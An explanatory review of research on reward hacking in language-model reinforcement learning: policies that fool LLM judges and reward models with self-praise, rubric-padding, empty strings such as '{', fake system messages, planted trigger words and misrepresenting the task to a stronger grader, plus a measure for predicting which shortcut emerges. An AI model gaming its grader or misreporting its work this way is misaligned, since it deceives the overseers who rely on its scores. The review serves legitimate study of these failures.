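
Loss from rephrasing: 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

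Share of the gain that came from style: 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

The other 57% remained after rephrasing, so it came from the content of the solutions. But the mathematics was no better, since almost all the answers were still wrong. Tiwari and colleagues describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed.

Rephrasing ordinary solutions barely affects this kind of score. Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions from an existing benchmark, and the average score from the larger, 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM fell by only 0.02. Making the solutions wordier or more concise lowered it by 0.03 or 0.04. The policy still found wording that the smaller PRM favored, because training kept reinforcing whatever scored well. A developer who ran only the rephrasing test would have wrongly concluded that the PRM ignores style. Inserting an unfounded assumption into a solution lowered the larger PRM's score by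 an average of 0.15, which is less than the trained policy's score fell when its wording was changed.

The 43% figure may not carry over to other settings. AIME problems are far too hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so it had almost no way to earn a higher score by solving them. A stronger model or easier problems would leave more room for real improvement.

Tiwari and colleagues also trained a policy with a second PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Because this model is designed to find the first wrong step, they scored each solution by its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the average score reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, and no further steps followed that could lower the score. Zhao and colleagues' policy learned a similar opener with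 an LLM judge, though their judge had a reference answer and this PRM did not.

### Responses that praise themselves

Rubric-based reinforcement learning gives style more room to affect the score, because the judge has to decide whether a long, open-ended response meets a list of criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 rubrics and improved its average on eight open-ended benchmarks by about 5%. They also had to analyze how policies had gamed the scores and add "defense" rubrics to penalize behavior such as flattery. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a judge in order to study them. They cite Huang and Zhuang's project among several that ran into self-praise,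 a flattering tone or excessive length.

Self-praise is text in a response that calls the response correct, complete or compliant with the criteria. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, measured how much reward self-praise can earn. They fine-tuned a small model on answers from a larger teacher model that could see the rubric, then trained the small model by reinforcement learning on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, a search for telltale words and phrases flagged 75.2% of the small model's responses for mentions of the rubric or self-praise.

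In one example from Wang, Shi and colleagues, the task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics for how likely a system is to be in each of its possible states. The excerpt they print from one response contains claims that the derivation is present, that the answer is at least 7,000 words long and that it meets the rubric. The judge gave this response a perfect 1.000, while a response from another policy that actually wrote out formulas scored 0.648.

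They then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, adding an instruction to give no credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone. The policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Since the regrading covered only 75.2% of the responses, the flagged ones must have lost an average of about 0.57 each (0.426 / 0.752). Qwen3-32B could therefore recognize many of these empty claims when prompted to look for them. Some of the drop may reflect only the stricter prompt, since they did not regrade the responses without such claims for comparison.

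The self-praise may have started with the teacher. Its prompt told it to maximize the rubric score, so its answers may have included claims of compliance, even though the prompt also told it not to mention the rubric. The small model would have picked up these claims by imitating the answers, and reinforcement learning would then have made them more common. A second policy learned from the same teacher by matching the teacher's next-token probabilities on text the policy had written itself. After reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of its responses.

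The policy that copied whole answers still gamed the grader in a separate run without the instruction to maximize the score. It learned to write outlines that received credit for material they did not contain.

### Rubrics that reward inclusion

A policy can also gain reward by adding the things a rubric lists, even when the judge applies the rubric accurately. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts by what the judge had to check. Items that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to items that require the judge to verify a claim or that penalize unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated.

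Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared the trained model's responses with those of the starting model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

The judges also rated the responses on a seven-point scale without the rubric. Completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. LLM judges often favor longer responses, so a preference for the shorter ones here is fairly strong evidence that training had made the responses worse. The link to the rubrics' emphasis on inclusion is less certain. Mahmoud and colleagues show that responses that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be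 longer and to contain more claims, but they did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away.

### Policies that also fool a stronger judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that the usual safeguard against all of this, a stronger judge that plays no part in training, can also fail. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the trusted judge and used its scores, from 0 to 9, to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which gave a score directly while others reasoned first. They then trained policies on general user requests, using the smaller judges' scores as the reward.

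Most policies trained against a judge that gave a score directly eventually earned the maximum score from that judge, while gpt-oss-120b scored them lower and lower. Larger judges, of up to 14 billion parameters, generally delayed this decline but didn't prevent it.

With judges that reasoned first, the trusted judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when Liu and colleagues read about 100 responses from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it was no longer doing what users asked. It consistently wrote text that misrepresented the task to the grader and endorsed its own response. Anyone using gpt-oss-120b as the oracle reward would still have thought that training was going well.

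The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 rated the policy's responses above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed this small model above Gemini 2.5. Policies based on two Qwen models did much worse there.

Changing the prompt helped much less than it had with self-praise on the science questions. The original prompt already had rules against manipulative responses, and Liu and colleagues added others aimed at this specific pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it after several attempts.

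The small judges' training seems to have affected whether policies could fool gpt-oss-120b. In the runs where they did, the judges had learned to imitate that model's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage and trained the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, the policies fooled only the judge they trained against. The two kinds of 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well on ordinary responses (85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), so that measure didn't predict the difference. A judge that imitates a stronger one may also acquire its weaknesses, and a policy that learns to exploit the copy can then exploit the original. But that can't fully explain the Arena-Hard result, because GPT-4.1 wasn't used to train either the judges or the policy.

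## Single words that raise the reward

The graders that favored headings or self-praise had accidental weaknesses, often several at once. Egashira and colleagues instead planted a single fault in an otherwise reliable checker so they could follow its effect from the first training step. They used decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can mark without error, and then altered the program to accept any response that contained a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong.

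Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B were each trained for 500 steps. Each step used 64 sums that the model had not trained on before, with four rollouts per sum. Both models started at about 20% accuracy, and the sums were easy enough for them to reach about 90% with the unaltered checker.

### "Certainly" and "python"

After training, Egashira and colleagues tested each policy on 500 new sums, with 16 attempts per sum. The table shows the accuracy of a single attempt and the share of sums solved at least once in 16 attempts, both in percent.

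| Checker used in training | Qwen, one attempt | Qwen, 16 attempts | OLMo, one attempt | OLMo, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 | 75.8 |
| Unaltered | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 92.8 |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 | 70.4 |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
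| Accepts "python" | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 21.2 |

Both words earned the same reward. At the start of training, responses without the chosen word were right about one time in five and so earned about 0.2 on average, while any response with the word earned 1. The optimizer therefore pushed the policy towards the word in both cases. Once almost every response contained it, the rewards no longer differed and learning stopped. Accuracy then depended on what the policy had learned to write along with the word.

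The policy added "Certainly!" to the start of its answers. Ordinary step-by-step arithmetic can follow this opening, so the policy kept working through the sums, mostly correctly. It stopped improving early because wrong answers now received as much reward as right ones.

When the word that raised the reward was "python", the policy wrote code instead. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output. In one example, it began a sensible program for the sum above but then gave the result as −33.054, when the correct answer is 79.637. Training reinforced this behavior, and the written arithmetic that had produced correct answers disappeared.

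The Qwen policy trained with "Certainly" solved nearly as many sums in 16 attempts as the one trained with the unaltered checker, so it had mainly become less reliable on any single attempt. Training with "python" did more damage, and that policy solved only 4.0% of the sums in 16 attempts, down from 86.2% before training.

Even the 64.3% may overstate what the policy learned with "Certainly". Part of the gain could come from the policy choosing its most likely answers more often, since Egashira and colleagues raised the untrained Qwen model's accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3% just by making its sampling less random.

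Random errors did far less harm. A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by only about 3 points. The results held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Conditional advantage

To predict whether a word will stall training or ruin it, Egashira and colleagues measured how good the responses containing it already are. They call this the word's conditional advantage:

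C(t) = the average of A* over all responses that contain the trigger t

Here A* is the advantage a response would have received from the unaltered checker. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group, and a negative value means they tend to be worse.

Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.94, and each wrong one has −0.94. If three rollouts contain the trigger and two of those are correct, the trigger's conditional advantage is (0.94 + 0.94 − 0.94) / 3, or 0.31. If only one of the three is correct, it is −0.31.

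They tested the idea on OLMo with trigrams, sequences of three tokens, because these are tied more closely to particular behaviors than single tokens are. From 9,216 responses by the untrained model, they picked 148 alphabetic trigrams that appeared in 5% to 15% of responses. They then trained 51 policies, each with a different trigram as the trigger, and describe four of them in detail.

| Trigram | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy | What the policy wrote |
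|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% | Correct sums, using the phrase for each addition |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% | Correct sums that begin with the phrase |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% | The prompt, over and over |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% | Correct sums without the phrase |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more frequent, whether they started out common or less common, because the policy learned them along with correct answers. Accuracy then stalled, as it had with "Certainly".

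For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the initial frequency mattered much more. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had similarly negative advantages, but the first was twice as common. "Reason step by" was part of the prompt's instructions, so the policy could earn the reward by copying the prompt. As the policy got better at sums, ordinary solutions earned reward more often, and "let me verify" faded before it could become dominant.

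A developer needs a trusted checker to calculate conditional advantage, and one good enough to provide A* could usually provide the reward as well. The measure is most useful when such a checker is impractical to run throughout training but practical for a sample of responses. Even then, the developer has to know which phrase to test. The experiment covered only phrases that appeared in at least 5% of responses, so it provides no evidence about rare ones.

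### Faults that policies exploit less easily

The same fault can severely harm one model and leave another unaffected. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, never wrote "python" while training on the sums, so it learned as well as it did with the unaltered checker. Rewarding "Certainly" harmed it more than it harmed the base models. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned model could already solve many sums without opening with that word, so rewarding it did little to encourage correct work.

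A trigger also does less damage if it works only some of the time. When "python" earned the reward in 80% of cases, accuracy improved slowly instead of collapsing permanently. The Qwen policy began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the word, and training went almost as well as with the unaltered checker. A wrong answer with the word then earned only half the reward of a right answer on average, and this difference was probably large enough for the policies to keep learning arithmetic.

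Length was harder to exploit than a word. When the checker accepted every response whose length fell within a set range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30%. The rate was highest for the range around 300, roughly the length responses reached anyway with the unaltered checker.

Accepting near misses made the base models plateau because getting close to the right answer is much easier than getting it exactly right. By about step 50, nearly every response earned the reward. Egashira and colleagues then accepted near misses only above or only below the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned reward, so the initial error rate was lower, but the policies ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. They seem to have learned to overestimate or underestimate from the one-sided reward.

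### When the checker rejects a format or a language

False negatives did much less lasting damage to accuracy. In one run, the checker rejected every correct answer that contained `\[`, the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula. The policies had often used this marker with the unaltered checker, but they learned to leave it out, and accuracy reached 85.2% for Qwen and 93.0% for OLMo. With the opposite rule, which rejected correct answers without the marker, Qwen reached 85.1% and OLMo 84.6%.

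The checker that rejected English caused a longer delay because it at first rejected almost every correct answer. Once Qwen had switched to Chinese and OLMo had learned to confuse the language detector, accuracy began to rise, since wrong answers still received no reward.

This recovery requires another way to write a correct answer. If a checker rejects every answer to a category of questions, changing the wording can't help, and the policy learns nothing from those questions.

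Two faults in one checker can also interact. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected all English responses and accepted any other response containing "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from writing "Certainly", so its learning was only delayed. OLMo kept using English words to get past the language detector, and it collapsed completely.

### Mixing in a trusted checker

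Using a reliable checker for every rollout may cost too much, so Egashira and colleagues used the faulty checker for most training steps and the unaltered one for the rest.

One trusted step in ten recovered most of the lost accuracy in runs that would otherwise have stalled. With "python", one trusted step in ten only slightly slowed the policy's collapse, while one in two prevented it.

In most cases the policy kept using the trigger, and the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. The policy had learned to combine the trigger with correct work. All responses then earned a reward of 1 on the faulty steps, so those steps had no effect and the policy learned only from the trusted ones. Mixing therefore protects accuracy but leaves the unwanted word in the responses. A developer would also have to guess how many trusted steps are needed, since the right number depends on a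 fault they may not have found yet.

### Planting "silver"

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a chosen word could fully replace a correct answer in earning the reward. Rewards are often a weighted sum instead, in which a favored word only adds to the score. The company ran each experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps.

The policy wrote short passages that had to follow a list of rules. One prompt asked for five lower-case sentences about the benefits of exercise, with no commas and at least two uses of "energy", among other requirements. A program checked the rules to produce the visible reward. The policy also got a hidden reward for using the word "silver", which no prompt mentioned. With w as the weight of the hidden reward, the total was

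reward = (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden

Suppose including the word "silver" adds w = 0.2 to the reward, and the remaining 0.8 is multiplied by the fraction of nine rules that a passage follows. A passage that follows eight rules but omits the word earns 0.8 × 8/9, or 0.71. A passage that follows only seven but includes the word earns 0.8 × 7/9 + 0.2, or 0.82, so training reinforces the worse passage more strongly.

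How quickly "silver" spread depended on how much the policy could still gain by following the rules. The table shows when the word reached half of all responses.

| How the visible reward worked | What happened to it | Steps until half of responses had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All rules must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
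| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

If all the passages fail the rules, or all pass them, only the word "silver" makes their rewards differ. When the policy can still get better at following the rules, doing so competes with using "silver" as a way to raise the reward. This competition slowed the shortcut in these runs but did not stop it.

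Prime Intellect also tried to block the word "silver" by adding a rule that banned the letter "v". Using the word now broke a rule, yet the shortcut became easier to learn. Many other common words contain a "v", so the rule was hard to follow and the visible reward soon stopped rising, while the policy could still gain from the hidden reward.

Warnings in the prompt did no better. With an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colors, "silver" took off at step 41, rather than step 64 without it. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 53 and 66. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made related words more likely, and that small models handle "do not" poorly. Another instruction allowed the models to optimize for any scoring pattern. It brought the takeoff forward to step 51 on the smaller model, but the larger model didn't learn the shortcut within 100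 steps. Prime Intellect gives only one figure for each condition, so differences of about ten steps could be chance.

Another set of runs tested how rare a word can be and still spread. The policy's only rule was to write stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Steps until half of responses had it |
|---|---|---|
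| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" was in 47.7% of responses at step 100 and still rising. Prime Intellect goes a little too far in concluding that no word is too rare to be exploited, only slower to spread. A word that the policy never writes can't earn a reward, as happened with "python" on the instruction-tuned Qwen model. Also, all six starting percentages match whole-number counts out of 640 responses, so "Tuesday" probably appeared once, "Copper" twice and "Ocean" three times, which is too few to rank the three words reliably. The runs do show that a developer can't rule out a shortcut just because it is missing from a few hundred responses.

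The share of responses containing "silver" stayed near zero at first, then rose to about half over roughly 20 steps. Differences in the hidden reward within groups drive the updates, and these differences were greatest around that point.

The planted word could also change the rest of the text. Rewarding "Tuesday" made "iron" more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The policy had moved from fairy tales towards more specific adventure stories, where a day of the week fits better. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such change, because a forest story can easily include a copper key.

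### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar shortcut that nobody planted. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors and didn't seem alarming at the time.

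With GPT-5.4, users and employees noticed many more mentions of goblins. This time, OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Its instructions described a playful, enthusiastic mentor who uses humor to undercut pretension. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

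The instructions explained some of this, but not why the word became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

The comparison doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the score. A response that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. To isolate the words' effect, OpenAI would have had to replace "goblin" in otherwise identical responses and rescore them, and it doesn't report doing so. The distinction made little difference for training, because the optimizer reinforces every word in a high-scoring response.

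OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to other prompts. During training, creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. For example, if the share of Nerdy responses containing them rose from 1% to 3%, the share of other responses containing them might have risen from 0.01% to 0.03%. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, so an update made under one prompt can change what the model writes under another.

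Fine-tuning probably spread the habit further. Developers often reuse a model's rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning of the next model. If some of those rollouts mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them more often, including during its own reinforcement learning. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

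It isn't clear how far the habit had spread to ordinary users by GPT-5.4. According to the blog post *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), use of "goblin" between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rose by 3,881.4% with the Nerdy personality but fell by 3.2% with the default one. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the nearly equal growth that OpenAI saw in training, unless later stages of training removed most of the effect. GPT-5.5 is clearer evidence of spread, because it never had a Nerdy personality but still used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

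OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then used creature words such as "goblin" less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that had favored these words and filtered examples containing them out of its data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress mentions of goblins. It has not reported how often a model trained without the faulty reward mentions them.

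### Why the goblins did less damage than "python"

OpenAI first noticed the goblin metaphors through complaints, and it contrasts them with faults that show up as falling test scores. A goblin metaphor or an opening "Certainly!" can accompany a correct answer, but writing "python" meant giving up the method that had produced correct answers.

The rewards differed too. Egashira and colleagues' faulty checker gave full marks to a wrong answer that contained the chosen word, so getting the sum right earned the policy no extra reward. OpenAI describes the personality reward as one of many small incentives. The others presumably still favored correct answers, and mentioning a goblin earned extra reward without making up for a bad response. "Silver" falls between these cases because it added to the visible reward but could also make up for broken rules.

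The frequent mentions of goblins were a milder fault than the "python" policy, but harder to catch. A trusted checker would have exposed the "python" policy within a few hundred steps, because almost all its answers were wrong. The same test would have missed the goblin mentions, which lasted through several model releases. OpenAI had to count particular words and compare the counts across personalities to find them.

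### Other verbal tics

Several newer models have had favorite words, but the public evidence doesn't show what reward was behind them. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (September 2026) quoted the standing instructions for Fable 5.1 in the Claude apps, where Anthropic tells the model to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because these words "come off as disingenuous". An earlier Claude Opus prompt, which Willison quoted in April, contained the same ban. Like OpenAI's instruction in Codex, the ban is meant to suppress the words without changing the training that produced them.

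Instructions to avoid a word don't always work. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) describes users of the coding tool Claude Code who wrote rules against "load-bearing" and still saw the word. One user had counted it 0.5 times per 10,000 words with Opus 4.6 and 12.0 times with Opus 4.7. One person's count is weak evidence for a 24-fold increase, though many others complained about the same word.

Jadhav offers a plausible explanation for an older habit, the phrase "You're absolutely right!", which Claude Code once wrote in reply to "Yes please." Anthropic's researchers found in 2023 that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their choices could learn to open with agreement. The phrase would then be a keyword shortcut, but nobody has traced it to a particular reward the way OpenAI did with goblins.

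A new model can use some phrases less often than its predecessor and others more often. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite of articles on 9,974 topics. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5, and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often. Graphite gave all the models the same prompt, without telling them to avoid particular words, so the changes probably came from training. Graphite's chief AI officer, Gregory Druck, guesses that developers test for well-known tics and try to remove them. The number of words and patterns that Graphite found at least twice as often as in human writing barely changed, from 2,666 to 2,548.

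## What decides which shortcut a model learns

Egashira et al. and Prime Intellect rewarded one chosen word at a time, so each policy had only one planted shortcut to find. A real LLM judge may accept several empty responses, including "{" and "Thought process:". Lyu et al. tried to predict which of these a policy would exploit first, using only measurements made before training.

### Exposure

A pattern gains from training only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure:

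exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's acceptance rate

The shortcut a model learns first should be the one expected to produce the most rewards per step at the start of training. Suppose each step has 256 rollouts. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and gets past the judge 60% of the time produces 256 × 0.04 × 0.60, or about 6.1, rewards per step. One that appears in 1% of responses and gets past the judge 90% of the time produces about 2.3. The policy should exploit the more common pattern first because it is rewarded almost three times as often, although an audit of the judge alone would rate the 90% weakness as worse.

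If a grader rewards a word every time, the policy's exposure to that reward depends only on how often it writes the word. In Prime Intellect's runs, common words took over sooner than rare ones, which is consistent with this.

Lyu and colleagues could not test the idea on an unmodified policy because Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct almost never wrote the relevant patterns. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses to candidate problems matched any of 14 known patterns. A judge that accepted all 19 would have produced about 0.03 rewards per step.

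They therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 examples. Most were the policy's own correct answers, and the rest were the 14 strings. They prepared three starting policies this way, and each string made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This varied each string's frequency while the judge's acceptance of it stayed the same.

They then ran GRPO for 300 steps with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four runs tested four of the judges on both hard and easy problems, nine tested the other three on hard problems, and three were controls without planted strings. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted responses that consisted of it had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

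### How well exposure predicted the winner

Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rate would have been correct in six of these runs, and predictions based only on frequency in two.

In five runs, the shortcut the model learned was neither the most common pattern nor the one with the highest acceptance rate from the judge. For example, suppose one pattern appears in 4% of responses and the judge accepts 15% of those, a second appears in 1.2% with 80% accepted, and a third appears in 0.3% with 95% accepted. Their exposures, which depend on both frequency and acceptance rate, would be 1.5, 2.5 and 0.7, so the model would learn the second pattern.

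The 12 runs started from only three policies, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent runs would be. The planted strings also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than in any ordinary dataset. To address both problems, Lyu and colleagues did six more runs, each with its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure would rank the two patterns differently from either acceptance or frequency. The table shows one run for each pair.

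| Judge | Planted pattern | Share of responses | Accepted | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that an advanced method proves the answer correct | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of correctness that cites unnamed theorems | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
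| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of correctness that cites unnamed theorems | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Text posing as a system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model exploited first in all six runs. Acceptance rate would have predicted the wrong pattern for the first two pairs, and frequency would have done so for the last pair.

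Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. Before takeoff, each exploited pattern in the main runs had earned between 234 and 804 rewards, so a pattern that earned them twice as fast took off in about half the time. Lyu and colleagues fitted this relationship, where t is the step and x the exposure:

ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln x

For the two patterns in the opening example, the formula predicts takeoff at about step 43 for the one with an exposure of 6.1 and step 119 for the one with 2.3. The six extra runs took off earlier, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, but still within the range Lyu and colleagues had recorded beforehand.

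No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 succeeded with the first four judges. For the other three judges, that cut-off correctly predicted in eight of nine runs whether exploitation would occur. It may not hold for runs much longer than 300 steps, because weaker patterns would have more time to be rewarded.

Huang and colleagues found that a policy exploited a fine-tuned judge but not the less accurate model it was fine-tuned from. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the original model accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in one. That difference in acceptance could be enough to explain Huang and colleagues' result.

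### Why hard problems make exploitation easier

None of the 12 runs on easy problems led to exploitation, even though some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4. The untrained policy had solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts and each easy one in five to seven. In both sets, the judges accepted 14.7% of the responses that matched a planted pattern, so they were no more lenient on the hard problems.

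The acceptance of ordinary responses made the difference. Early in training, the judges that could be exploited accepted 19% to 23% of all responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. In GRPO, a pattern's average advantage depends on how its acceptance rate f compares with the rate q for the whole group:

average advantage ≈ (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

An empty phrase that is accepted 60% of the time has an average advantage of 0.4 / 0.4, or 1.0, on hard problems where q is 20%. On easy problems where q is 65%, its average advantage is −0.05 / 0.48, or about −0.1. The phrase therefore becomes more common on hard problems and slightly less common on easy ones, where an honest attempt is more likely to be accepted.

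Lyu and colleagues did not fully isolate difficulty, because their hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of two datasets. But the judges' acceptance rates differed by about as much within one dataset, so at least the difference in advantage was not caused by the mixture.

Difficulty may also encourage cheating even when a model isn't being trained. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text versions of Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, all with planted ways to cheat. For most models and games, cheating became more frequent as the puzzles got harder. GRPO's advantage estimates can't explain this result, because the models weren't being trained during the tests. In a training run, both effects could encourage cheating.

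The order of the problems matters too. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with loopholes in the tests. Presenting easier problems first is common practice, but cheating became widespread earlier with this order than with many others. They suggest this is because the hard problems come late in training, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with a cheat the model has already found.

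More rollouts per problem could also make cheating appear earlier, probably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare cheat. Changing the learning rate shifted the timing as well. Some policies that cheated more often before training took longer to reach the point where half their responses were cheats. Lyu and colleagues kept the training settings fixed and compared patterns within a run, so these results don't contradict theirs, but their formula for timing probably won't carry over to a run with different settings.

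Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few small runs how cheating on one problem spreads to others. From ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted when cheating would typically begin in eight new set-ups of the larger model, with an error of 11.3%. The timing is therefore predictable, but only with data from some training runs in the same environment.

### When another shortcut takes over

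Exposure predicts only the first shortcut, because that shortcut loses its advantage as the policy adopts it. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:", the judge at first accepted about a fifth of responses. "Thought process:" had the higher acceptance rate, but "{" was almost four times as common, so it was rewarded more often. Once most responses were "{", the group's acceptance rate approached 69%, the rate for "{", which left "{" with almost no advantage. "Thought process:", at 86%, still had an average advantage of about (0.86 − 0.69) / 0.46, or 0.37, and it had replaced "{" by the end of the run.

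In three of the four runs that paired a common pattern with one the judge accepted more readily, the policy first exploited the common pattern and then switched to the other. The switches began 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first exploit. In the fourth run, the policy stopped writing the more accepted pattern before it could take over, so the common pattern remained dominant. A pattern's frequency matters most at the start, while the judge's acceptance rate matters more later, provided that the policy still occasionally writes the more accepted pattern.

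Developers often block an exploit once they find it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited, and the policy exploited a different one after delays of only 10 and 20 steps.

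Exposure correctly predicted which shortcut the model learned in three of the four runs. In the fourth, it predicted fake system messages, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. Because the judge was already accepting 26% of all responses, these messages had almost no advantage, and they never spread. A score that combines frequency with average advantage avoids this mistake, though it ranked the shortcut the model did learn in that run only second.

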